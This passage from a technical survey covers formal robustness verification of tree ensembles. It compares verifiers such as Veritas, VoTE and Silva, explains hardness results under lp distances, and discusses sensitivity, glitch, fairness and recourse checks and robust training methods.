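Depth has a similar effect. On the Higgs data, Veritas solved 78.3% of the queries exactly for trees of depth 3 and 7.5% for trees of depth 8, while the share solved by merging fell from 26.9% to zero. Guidance helps a lot, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth. When Veritas runs out of time, it still returns useful bounds. The gap between its upper and lower bounds was at most half of the upper bound in over 95% of the queries on three of the datasets, and in 69% on Higgs.

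The conference version of 2021 omits all three of these experiments, so their figures rest on the preprint alone.

### Veritas, merging and the integer program on seven datasets

The conference version instead compares certified radii with the exact r* on larger robustness benchmarks. These are averages per input:

| Dataset | Merging: radius ÷ r* | Merging: time | Veritas: radius ÷ r* | Veritas: time | Integer program: time |
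|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 56.9% | 2.9 s | 99.2% | 0.5 s | 37 s |
| Clothing images | 86.8% | 0.25 s | 90.8% | 6.5 s | 85 s |
| HIGGS | 46.3% | 2.9 s | 88.1% | 1.5 s | 2,640 s |
| ijcnn1 | 90.0% | 2.8 s | 99.5% | 0.33 s | 9.3 s |
| Digits, all ten | 83.5% | 4.3 s | 85.5% | 2.2 s | 30 s |
| Web spam | 68.5% | 1.2 s | 94.7% | 1.3 s | 36 s |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 91.7% | 0.07 s | 95.1% | 1.6 s | 0.66 s |

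The gain is large on forest cover, HIGGS and web spam but small on the images. On all ten digits, Veritas certifies only two percentage points more than merging. The near-perfect digit results in the preprint came from a much smaller model.

Merging does best when its first round is enough, because that round removes many impossible pairs without computing any h(s). On clothing images, merging took a twenty-fifth of the time Veritas needed. This accounts for most of the difference in total time over all the inputs in the table, which was about 2.2 hours for merging and 2.7 for Veritas. The main advantages of Veritas are therefore tighter bounds and control over the running time. Its running times also varied little between inputs, with standard deviations of at most a third of a second, whereas merging's varied widely.

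The integer program took 114 hours on the same inputs. Stopping it early would still give bounds on r*, but these stay loose until shortly before the end. Devos and colleagues calculated that stopping as soon as the lower bound reached 80% of the upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas came within 20% of r* on 82% of the inputs. But for the 1,000-tree model that distinguishes 2 from 6, the integer program was exact and also faster than Veritas, and the researchers could not explain why.

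### Splitting the input space: VoTE and Silva

Two other tools, VoTE and Silva, start from the attacker's range and cut it into smaller boxes until they can decide each one. The first version of VoTE listed every box on which the ensemble's output is constant. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) found this practical for ensembles of up to 25 trees on data with few features.

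In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, the same researchers avoid most of that listing. For each box, VoTE adds up the trees' lowest reachable outputs and, separately, their highest, as in the crude check. The box passes if every score between these two sums gives the right class, and fails if none does. Otherwise, VoTE picks a tree it hasn't used yet and splits the box along the boundaries of that tree's leaves.

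For a random forest that predicts collisions between two vehicles, with 25 trees of depth 15, the change cut the time to check 3,000 test inputs from 27 minutes to 2 seconds. On digit images, where an attacker could change every pixel by one grey level, the new version checked a forest of 50 trees of depth 10 in 2.1 hours but did not finish with 75 trees in 7 hours. Some inputs take much longer than others, and in one of the long runs a single image took 34% of the total time.

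Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) argue in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* that the algorithm is well suited to massive parallel computing. This makes sense because the boxes can be checked independently.

Silva works in much the same way, but Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, derive it from abstract interpretation. This technique from program analysis runs a program on whole sets of values at once and computes a set that is sure to contain all the results. Silva uses boxes as its sets. An axis-parallel split cuts a box into two exact boxes, so following a path through a tree loses no information. The only imprecision comes from adding up trees that still have several reachable leaves, and it disappears once Silva has split on every tree. Ranzato and Zanella use this to prove that the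 method is sound and complete. (Their printed pseudocode adds each leaf's whole box to the list, but it should add only the part inside the box being split.)

For images, they compared Silva with VoTE on digit models, again with changes of one grey level:

| Model | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 20 s | 11 s |
| Forest, 50 trees of depth 10 | 73 min | 128 min |
| Forest, 75 trees of depth 5 | 138 min | over 7 h |
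| Boosted, 100 trees of depth 10 | 2.5 min | 16 min |
| Boosted, 150 trees of depth 10 | 158 min | over 7 h |

Silva was faster on the larger models. But on the two models that VoTE couldn't finish, Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image and left about 0.8% of the images undecided. With a similar limit, VoTE could also have skipped its hardest images.

Model size doesn't predict these times well. In VoTE's own paper, VoTE took 6.5 hours to check a boosted model of 50 trees of depth 10 and found it robust on 16% of the images. In the comparison with Silva, VoTE checked a boosted model of the same size in 5 seconds and found it robust on 92%. Random forests of that size gave almost identical results in both papers, so the boosted models probably differed, for example in their learning rate.

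Silva is also slow on some inputs. It took nearly 7 hours to check a boosted model with 30 trees of depth 7 on 10,000 inputs of sensor readings from electric motors, with changes of 1% per feature. It decided 99% of the inputs in under 30 seconds each, but the slowest took 14 minutes.

Devos and colleagues left both tools out of their experiments because neither computes a distance. A binary search could turn the tools' yes/no answers into a radius, but the published digit tests cover only the smallest possible change. In the seven-dataset comparison, the average r* for digits was about ten grey levels, where many more leaves are reachable.

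These tools are closely related to Veritas. The leaves in a partial combination define a box, and expanding the combination splits that box along the next tree. To certify an input at a fixed radius, Veritas has to expand every combination whose value is zero or more, and VoTE has to split every box whose highest possible score is zero or more. For a two-class model, these are the same boxes when both take the trees in the same order. Both need two splits for the running example at ε = 0.2.

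Guidance therefore saves no work when the input is robust and the tool runs to the end. Ranzato and Zanella make a similar point about Silva, which examines the most suspicious boxes first but still has to process all of them if the input is robust. However, best-first search can find attacks sooner, and it can report a numerical bound if it has to stop early.

### Searching over several classes at once

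As the previous section showed, comparing classes in pairs can't always decide whether a targeted attack exists. Devos, Cascioli and Davis solve this by changing the value that Veritas gives to a partial combination. For each rival class, they subtract the lowest total the rival could still get from the highest total the target class could still reach, and they use the smallest difference as the value. No input in the combination's box can give the target a lead over its strongest rival that is larger than this value.

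Their forest with three classes shows how this works. The leaves hold these votes:

| Tree | Leaf | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age under 40 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | age 40 or over | 5 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | height under 200 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | height 200 or more, age under 50 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 2 | height 200 or more, age 50 or over | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | body mass index under 28 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
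| 3 | index 28 or more, height under 200 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | index 28 or more, height 200 or more | 1 | 17 | 2 |

The search tests whether class 1 can ever win by bounding its lead over the strongest rival. Class 1 can total at most 5 + 5 + 8 = 18, while classes 2 and 3 total at least 3 and 5, so the first bound is 18 - 5 = 13. Splitting on the first tree lowers the bound to 16 - 8 = 8 for people under 40 and 18 - 19 = -1 for everyone else. Splitting the under-40s by height gives -3 and -4. The highest remaining bound is -1, so two expansions prove that this forest never predicts class 1, even though class 1 outscores class 2 for some people and class 3 for others.

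For boosted models, the direct search takes longer than comparing pairs, because it covers the trees of all classes together instead of two sets at a time. On digits, it averaged 0.84 seconds per query, while all the pairwise comparisons together took less than 0.01 seconds. In a random forest, the classes share the same trees, and the direct search was faster on four of seven datasets. On handwritten letters, for example, it took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.21. All of these models were small, with at most 20 trees per class or 40 per forest, and the researchers chose the sizes so that no query would time out.

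The same approach can check ordinary robustness in one search, by looking for the smallest lead of the predicted class over its strongest rival. Pairwise comparison already gives the correct result, so this would be worthwhile only if it were faster. The published running times cover only targeted attacks, so they don't show whether the single search is faster.

### Reusing work from one input to the next

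Evaluating a test set means solving thousands of similar problems on the same model. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks on a model tend to change the same few features. On digits and web spam, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

The method first attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. For every later input, it allows changes only to the features that changed most often and fixes the rest. Any split on a fixed feature then has a known outcome, so the method can delete the branch the input cannot take and pass a much smaller ensemble to Veritas or the integer program. An attack on the pruned ensemble also works on the full one, because the altered input follows the same paths in both.

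However, a failed search on the pruned ensemble doesn't prove that no attack exists. If x2 is fixed at 0.5 in the running example, tree C always outputs -2.5 and no change to x1 can produce a positive score. The pruned search would find no attack at any radius, although the full ensemble has one just past 0.4. The researchers choose the number of features with a statistical test that aims to keep the share of missed attacks below 25% with 90% confidence. In their experiments, the pruned search missed 6.4% of attacks on average while using 19% of the features.

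A mixed version restores the guarantee by running the full search whenever the pruned one fails or exceeds a short time limit. On 10,000 inputs from each of ten datasets, the speedups were:

| Solver | Pruned search only | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 2.4 to 25.4 times | 1.6 to 7.1 times |
| Veritas | 1.6 to 35.9 times | 1.0 to 4.5 times |

(The figures for the integer program leave out six random forests on which the full search ran into a six-hour limit.)

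These gains come from inputs that can be attacked. For boosted models, the mixed version needed the full search only 8% of the time, so nearly all inputs had an attack within the chosen radius. On a robust model, most inputs would go through both searches, and the time spent on the pruned one would be wasted. A time limit keeps this small, at 0.1 seconds per input for Veritas and 1 second for the integer program. The method therefore works well for measuring robust test error faster on fragile models, but it does little for certification.

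A search can also reuse earlier results when the radius changes but the inputs stay the same. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* searches for the radius at which attacks succeed on about 10% of the inputs that a forest classifies correctly. It stores the closest attack found so far for each input, so at a new radius it checks only the inputs without a stored attack within that radius. Running the search on a forest with a tenth of the trees cut the time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000. Once a forest had enough trees, the estimated radius depended little on their number, but on the more complex datasets it shrank as the trees got deeper.

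That 2025 study still solved Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program with an open-source solver, and the running time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. Other recent work applies guided search and anytime bounds to new problems. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use Veritas to check tree ensembles that choose actions, and they found it far faster than Z3 or Gurobi. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on fairness that tighten as it runs.

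## Do the methods extend to other attackers and other properties?

The methods extend to other distances, to attackers with a separate limit on each feature, and to properties of the whole model, but verification usually becomes harder. For boosted stumps, exact verification is fast under l-infinity and l0 distance but NP-complete under l1 and l2. Checking a property of the whole model usually requires searching over two or three inputs at once.

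### Why l-infinity is the easy case

The inputs within l-infinity distance ε of x form a box, so the attacker can change each feature independently. Both the fast method for stumps and the graph of overlapping boxes rely on this, as explained in the second section. In two dimensions, the attacker's range is a diamond under l1 distance and a disc under l2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, point out that the attacker can then be able to reach every leaf in a combination individually but not the region where they all intersect.

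The running example shows this at an l1 radius of 0.45. Tree A's +3 leaf is 0.4 away from the input (0.5, 0.5), tree C's -0.5 leaf is 0.15 away, and tree B's -1 leaf contains the input. The three boxes overlap in pairs and their outputs total +1.5, so the graph test reports an attack. But moving the input into all three boxes at once requires both the 0.4 and 0.15 changes, which add up to 0.55 and exceed the radius.

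The fix is to measure the distance to the intersection itself. The intersection is a box, so the gaps that the single-tree method computes give the distance to it under any of the four measures. For the only positive cell in the example, this gives the values of r* from the first section: 0.4 in l-infinity, about 0.43 in l2, 0.55 in l1 and 2 in l0. Applying the same calculation to each leaf solves the single-tree problem for all four measures.

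A certified l-infinity radius is also valid for l1 and l2, since a change of l1 or l2 size ε can't move any feature by more than ε. But it may be much smaller than the true l1 or l2 radius. For example, moving 100 features by 0.01 each is a change of 0.01 in l-infinity and 1 in l1. The certificate gives no guarantee for l0, because an l0 attacker can move the chosen features any distance.

### Stumps when the attacker picks a few features

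For l0 distance, Wang and colleagues give an exact method for stumps that is even simpler than the l-infinity one. For each feature, it finds the largest gain the attacker can get by changing that feature to any value. It then sorts the gains and adds up the k largest, where k is the number of features the attacker may change. This is exact because the limit of k changes is the only constraint linking the features.

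The altered example from the second section, in which tree C is a stump, starts at a score of -4.5. Moving x1 above 0.9 raises A + B from -2 to +2, a gain of 4. Moving x2 above 0.65 adds 2 to the score. One change brings the score to -0.5 at best, and both bring it to +1.5, so r* is 2.

One breast cancer model, with 20 stumps trained for l-infinity robustness, had a robust test error of 10.94% when the changes could add up to at most 0.3, but 95.62% when the attacker could change a single feature without limit. Since the method is exact, these errors reflect real attacks and not a weakness of the verifier. A model that separates the digits 1 and 5 did much better, with an error of 4.5% when one pixel could change.

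### Why l1 and l2 are hard even for stumps

Under l1 or l2, every threshold the attacker crosses uses up part of a shared budget. Suppose three features each have one stump, and the attacker must move them by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to cross their thresholds. The crossings raise the score by 5, 3 and 3, and the l1 budget is 0.4. The first crossing has the highest gain, both in total and per unit of distance, but it leaves too little budget for either of the others. The second and third together use 0.4 and raise the score by 6. If the starting score is -5.5, only that pair flips the prediction.

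This is the knapsack problem, in which a thief chooses items of different weights and values for a bag of limited capacity. Wang and colleagues use it to prove that exact verification of stumps is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and infinity, where the lp distance is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For p below 1 this isn't a distance in the strict mathematical sense, but the proof still works. Each item becomes a feature with one stump. If the item weighs w, the stump's threshold lies at a distance of w^(1/p) from the input, so crossing it adds exactly w to the sum inside the brackets and changes the score by the item's value. With a capacity of C, the radius is C^(1/p), and the starting score is set so that only a total value of at least D flips the prediction. An attack therefore exists exactly when some set of items has a total weight of at most C and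 a total value of at least D.

(The printed proof has two slips at the boundaries. It moves features exactly onto thresholds that its stumps only count as crossed beyond that point, and it treats a score of zero as negative. With whole-number values, letting each stump switch at its threshold and starting the score half a unit closer to zero repairs both.)

### A sound bound from a rounded budget

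Dynamic programming solves knapsack problems quickly when the budget comes in a modest number of equal steps. Wang and colleagues round the attacker's budget to such steps, always in the attacker's favour, which keeps the bound sound.

For an input in the negative class, let C(b, j) be the highest contribution of feature j when it changes by less than b steps. Let D(a, j) be an upper bound on the total contribution of the first j features when their changes add up to less than a steps. Then

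$$D(a, j+1) = \max_{1 \le b \le a} \big( D(a-b+1,\, j) + C(b,\, j+1) \big)$$

The +1 makes the bound sound. A change that counts as b steps may use only slightly more than b - 1, which leaves nearly a - b + 1 steps for the other features. Without the +1, the program could miss an attack that splits the budget between grid points.

In the altered example, the nearest l1 attack lowers x1 by 0.1 and raises x2 by 0.15, so r* is 0.25. With steps of 0.1, the program certifies every radius below 0.2. With steps of 0.05, it certifies every radius below 0.25, so the result is effectively exact. Finer steps take more computation. The formula adds up the changes, which is right for l1. For l2, the squares of the changes add up, so the budget must be the squared radius.

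### Merging trees under a shared budget

For ordinary trees, Wang and colleagues keep the merging algorithm and add a distance check. They first discard every leaf further than ε from the input. Whenever the algorithm merges leaves, they discard the intersection if it is also further than ε away.

The check works only within a group of merged trees. When the algorithm adds up the best outputs of the remaining groups, each group can spend the whole budget. The running example shows the effect on the certified radius:

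| Stage | l-infinity | l1 |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A and B merged | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All three merged | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Until the last merge, the l1 radius is no better than the l-infinity radius, because the attacker can use the full budget on x1 in one group and on x2 in another.

In the published tests this hardly mattered. The table compares the exact robust test error under l1 changes, from the integer program, with the upper bound from each faster method. All the models have 20 stumps or 20 trees, trained for l-infinity robustness:

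| Dataset | l1 radius | Stumps, exact | Stumps, dynamic program | Trees, exact | Trees, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 8.03% | 8.03% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 33.12% | 33.12% |
| Images of shoes | 0.1 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Digits, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 4.20% | 4.20% |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 8.60% | 8.80% |

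The dynamic program was 40 to 120 times as fast as the integer program, and merging was 2 to 8 times as fast. But these were easy problems, since the integer program took about a tenth of a second or less per input. The merging runs combined trees in groups of three, twice, so one group held up to nine of the 20 trees. A model with hundreds of trees would leave many more groups, each with its own full budget, and the bound would probably be looser.

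### Limits and prices for each feature

An attacker may be able to change some features more than others, or in only one direction. As long as each feature has its own fixed interval, the attacker's range is still a box, and all the l-infinity methods apply unchanged. In the running example, if x1 can move by 0.45 but x2 by only 0.1, the attacker can't raise x2 above 0.65, so the input is safe. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* uses such limits, with a tolerance of 10% of the range for each numerical feature and zero for each categorical one.

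Hossain and colleagues let each feature have its own cost function, which must not decrease as the feature moves further. The total cost is the sum over the features. Some features can be immutable, and others can only rise or only fall. Moving each feature to the nearest allowed point in its interval then gives the lowest total cost of entering a box.

This is l1 distance with a more general rule for how much of the budget each change uses, and it has the same difficulty. Hossain and colleagues prove that no set of separate limits on the features can reproduce a shared budget. With two features and a budget of 1, a limit of 1 on each allows a total of 2, while a limit of 0.5 on each rules out using the whole budget on one feature. Their algorithm therefore tracks how much of the budget is used along each path through a tree. Only one feature's share can change at a split, so the update takes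 constant time.

The integer program can also use such prices, since it already assigns a fixed cost to each interval of each feature.

### Categories and dependencies

A categorical feature such as colour usually becomes several columns, one per value, with a 1 in the matching column and 0 in the rest. Changing red to blue alters two columns, so it counts as 2 in l0 distance. A verifier that treats the columns as separate numbers also covers inputs with two colours or none.

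If a method treats the one-hot columns as independent numbers, its certificate is still sound, because it checks all the valid inputs along with some invalid ones. But the certified radius may be too small, and an attack it finds may not be a valid input. Suppose three leaves require "not red", "not green" and "not blue", and these are the only colours. Any two of the leaves share a valid colour, but no valid colour satisfies all three. When the columns are treated as numbers, the three leaves overlap at the input whose colour columns are all 0. Pairwise overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that the leaves share a valid input, so a box-based method needs an extra check. In an integer program, one equation that makes the columns sum to 1 is enough.

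Other dependencies link different features, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. These have slanted boundaries, which boxes can't represent exactly. Kantchelian and colleagues' program has no variables for the feature values, so it would need extra ones to express these dependencies. Veritas supports only a limited range of constraints, so Jain and colleagues encode richer ones as additional trees and variables. In a simple version, an added tree outputs -100 on impossible inputs and 0 elsewhere, so a search for positive scores avoids the impossible inputs.

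Whole-number features are easier. If a split lies at 3.5 and the feature is a count, the attacker has to reach 4, so the verifier can round the ends of each interval and still work with boxes.

### From changed features to real actions

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, argue that attacks designed for images often produce impossible records when applied to tables. Their tool, AURORA (unrelated to the verifier Silva), rounds values where necessary, keeps one active column per category, and gives less weight to attacks that are invalid or that move the record beyond a distance threshold based on the data. This makes the attacks more believable, but AURORA only runs attacks, so it can't give a lower bound on r*.

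A certified radius covers every real action that keeps the features within that radius, but an easy action can move them outside it. A spammer who pastes a page of ordinary text into a message changes dozens of word counts, which takes seconds but may move the message a long way in feature space. Conversely, an attack just outside the radius may require a combination of values that nobody can produce, in which case the model is safer than one would conclude from r*.

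Cost functions can also be wrong. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, one cost function measured the effort of a change by how many people it would overtake, using a smoothed estimate of the population. On an income dataset, it assigned a cost of only 0.0003 to a rise in capital gains from 0 to 1. Almost everyone then appeared able to change the decision at an acceptable cost, and the researchers left that result out of their comparison. An exact bound computed with this cost function would have been just as misleading.

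### Sensitivity to chosen features

Everything so far concerns one given input. For a property of the whole model, the input is also unknown, so the solver needs two copies of the input's variables. Without a fixed input, it can no longer delete most leaves in advance for being too far away.

A model is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features get different classes. If the features are protected attributes such as race or gender, such a pair is evidence of discrimination. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) also require both predictions to be confident. They convert each score s to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(-s)), and require one input's probability to be at least 0.5 + p and the other's to be at most 0.5 - p, for a given margin p.

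The running example is sensitive to both features when p is 0. With x2 at 0.7, raising x1 from 0.5 to 0.95 moves the score from -2.5 to +1.5, or the probability from 0.08 to 0.82. With x1 at 0.95, raising x2 can only move the score from -0.5 to +1.5, or the probability from 0.38 to 0.82. At p = 0.2, the model is therefore sensitive to x1 but not to x2.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the check is NP-hard even for one feature and trees of depth 3. They again use one tree per clause of a 3-SAT formula, but first add a variable that must be true. Changing that variable can then flip the prediction exactly when the formula has a solution.

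*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is hard even for stumps. A short argument makes this plausible. Suppose each ordinary feature contributes either 0 or a fixed whole number, the sensitive feature contributes 0 or 1, and the model adds a constant of -S - 0.5. The sensitive feature can then flip the prediction only if the other contributions total exactly S, and deciding whether any numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given total is NP-complete. For a fixed input, the other contributions are known, so the check is trivial.

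Ahmad and colleagues translate the question into linear inequalities over true/false variables, for which specialised solvers exist, and report that their tool runs about ten times faster than earlier ones. Varshney and colleagues return to integer programming and handle up to 800 trees of depth 8. They also keep the pairs close to the training data, because earlier methods often found pairs that resembled no real record.

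### Counting the sensitive regions

One sensitive pair may be a rare exception or a sign of a widespread problem. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the input space into cells at the thresholds and count the sensitive ones. A cell is sensitive if crossing at most d thresholds of the chosen features can change the score by more than a gap G. In the running example, with x1 as the chosen feature, d = 1 and G = 2, two of the eight cells are sensitive. These are the two bottom cells on either side of x1 = 0.4, with scores of -1.5 and -4.5.

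Both scores are negative, so this definition counts large jumps in the score whether or not the class changes. It also gives a tiny region of the input space the same weight as a wide one. The count is useful for comparing similar models but doesn't estimate how many people are affected.

Their tool, XCount, represents each tree as a decision diagram, a graph that tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stores identical parts only once. Adding up the diagrams of all the trees usually takes too much memory, so XCount fixes a pair of settings for the sensitive features, deletes branches that neither setting can reach, and subtracts the two versions of each tree before adding up the differences. It repeats this for every pair of settings and combines the results by random sampling, which avoids counting a region twice. The estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true count with a chosen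 probability.

With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, while the next best tool solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, so it still can't handle most large ensembles.

### Glitches

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as three nearby inputs that differ in one feature, where the middle one gets a different class from the outer two. For example, if a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65 and an otherwise identical record, something is probably wrong. The glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

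A small r* is often unavoidable, since any cut-off leaves some people just below it. A glitch is harder to justify because the output also reverses direction. The running example's score dips between x1 = 0.4 and x1 = 0.6, but the class stays negative throughout, so the classifier has no glitch.

Deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues extend Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program to three copies of the input, which must match in all features but one and be in the right order along that feature. The solver can check for a glitch above a given magnitude or search for the largest. It found glitches in almost every model they tried, and within 5,000 seconds it identified the largest in 10 of 15 models.

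In a breast cancer model, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell shape increased slightly. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. It occurred only when the other features took particular values, a combination that real patients may never have. The researchers suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this.

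### Measuring fairness

BoxQTE, the tool introduced in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measures the share of the input space where the model is fair. An input counts as fair if no change to the sensitive features, combined with small changes to the others, alters its class. The user can exclude inputs whose predictions fall below a confidence threshold. Without this threshold, any model that uses a continuous feature has some unfair inputs next to its decision boundary.

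In the running example, suppose x2 is the sensitive feature and x1 can't change. Only inputs with x1 above 0.9 can change class, so the model is fair on 90% of the space. If x1 is the sensitive feature instead, every input with x2 above 0.65 can change class, so the model is fair on only 65% of the space.

BoxQTE uses the solver Z3 to find pairs of leaf combinations that have different classes and are close enough for a person to move from one to the other. It widens the second combination's box by the tolerance and intersects it with the first's, which gives a box of unfair inputs. It then adds up the volumes of these boxes without counting overlaps twice. The tool can stop at any time and still give bounds, by treating the unexamined part as entirely unfair for the lower bound and entirely fair for the upper. If it has examined 60% of the space and found 5% of the whole space to be unfair,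 the fair share is between 55% and 95%.

On models with 50 trees of depth 3, BoxQTE computed the exact share in all 25 test cases, taking 131 seconds on average. The best version of a method adapted from neural networks finished nine of them within the 10-minute limit. For a German credit model, gender could change the decision on 2.2% of the input space. Most possible inputs match no real person, so the share of real applicants affected could be much higher or lower.

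### Certified recourse

A change that counts as an attack on the model can also help a rejected applicant get approved. The applicant has recourse exactly when r*, measured by how difficult the changes are for that applicant, is within the budget. If a rejected applicant has recourse, the model is not robust for that applicant within the same budget.

The single-pass certifier of Hossain and colleagues commits to one branch of each tree, and its result depends on how far down it commits. In the running example with an l1 budget of 0.6, committing only to the first split of tree A guarantees an output of +1. Trees B and C then bring the total to -0.5, so the certifier certifies nothing. Committing to A's +3 leaf instead makes the total +1.5 and certifies a change with an l1 size of just over 0.55. But committing further down can also hurt, because the smaller box may exclude good leaves in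 later trees.

The researchers checked 35,009 rejected people with an exact solver. On models trained by their own method, CERBO, 79% had recourse. A heuristic search found it for 77% and the certifier for 57%, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a person has no recourse. On ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM models, the certifier found recourse for 0.1% to 23% of rejected people, depending on the dataset and budget, while the search found it for 9% to 73%.

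A lender may also want to guarantee recourse to a given share of future applicants. Hossain and colleagues train several candidate models and count, on a separate sample, how many rejected people have a verified action. They then deploy the most accurate candidate whose lower confidence bound on the recourse rate meets the target. When search supplied the verified actions, CERBO's candidates could guarantee a recourse rate of 70% in 11 of 12 settings, compared with two for the earlier method, RABIT. The guarantee holds with 90% probability, and only if future applicants come from the same population as the sample.

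## Can training enlarge the radius that can be certified?

Training can enlarge the radius, often severalfold. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained two boosted models to tell the handwritten digits 2 and 6 apart. Ordinary training gave an average r* of 0.064. A method that chooses each split for the worst case gave 0.315, and accuracy barely changed (99.7% instead of 99.8%). Later training methods minimise a certified bound directly, which makes the models more robust and fast certificates nearly exact. Robust training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

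### Why ordinary thresholds are easy to cross

Ordinary training scores a split by how well it separates the classes. One common measure is Gini impurity, which is 1 - p² - q² for a group in which the two classes have shares p and q. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and training picks the split with the lowest score.

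This score doesn't depend on how far the examples are from the threshold. The threshold usually lies halfway between two neighbouring values, and in a large dataset those values can be almost identical. In images of digits, most pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and Andriushchenko and Hein found that in ordinary models, almost all thresholds lie very close to one of these two values. A tiny change to a pixel can then cross the threshold.

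Suppose there are ten training examples, five per class, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. On x1, the negative examples lie between 0.45 and 0.49 and the positive ones between 0.51 and 0.55. On x2, four negative examples lie between 0.10 and 0.25 and the fifth is at 0.80, while the positive ones lie between 0.75 and 0.95.

| Split | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini score | Worst-case Gini score |
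|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 at 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2 at 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Ordinary training splits on x1. But every example is within 0.1 of the split threshold, so the attacker can push all ten to the same side and leave an even mix of classes. A method that compares worst-case scores splits on x2 instead, because no example is close enough to that threshold to be pushed across it.

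### Training on attacked examples

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden a digit model by training it on attacked images, a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image, using a fast attack that changes the most damaging pixel first. They then trained the new tree on both the original and altered images. Training used more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds. The resulting model had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original model, but its trees were also deeper.

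The hardened model had the largest l0 distances of all the models compared, but its l1, l2 and l-infinity distances were well below those of the ordinary boosted model. The evidence for these losses is stronger than the evidence for the gain, because the hardened model's published distances are only upper bounds on r*. A low upper bound proves that a model is fragile, but when the bound is high, r* could still be much smaller.

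One likely reason for the losses is that an l0 attacker can move a pixel all the way from 0 to 1, so the position of a threshold makes no difference to the attack. Training on l0 attacks therefore does not push the model's thresholds away from the data. Chen and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that boosting never revises a finished tree, so the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the sum. By contrast, when a neural network trains on attacks, every update can change the whole model.

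Training on attacks works better when the attacks use the same distance in which robustness is measured. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees on l-infinity attacks, which they found by random search. On the digits 2 and 6, this cut the robust test error at radius 0.3 from 89.6% to 15.1%. Their own method, which trains on a proved bound, reached 3.8%.

### Scoring each split for the worst case

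The method of Chen and colleagues changes how training scores a split. For a given threshold, only examples within ε of it can change sides. The method computes the score as if an attacker had divided these examples between the two sides to make the split as uninformative as possible. Training then picks the split with the best score.

Finding the attacker's best choice means solving an integer program with one variable per ambiguous example, and training would have to do this for every feature and threshold. For boosted trees, the robust training algorithm therefore tries only four cases: leave the ambiguous examples where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or swap those on the left with those on the right. It then uses the worst of the four scores. This takes constant time per threshold and requires only a small change to XGBoost.

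A real attacker may have a better option than these four, so the method can overestimate how robust a split is. It also gives no guarantee for the finished model. The researchers used the integer program to measure the exact r* of their smaller two-class models:

| Dataset | ε in training | r*, ordinary | r*, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
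| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

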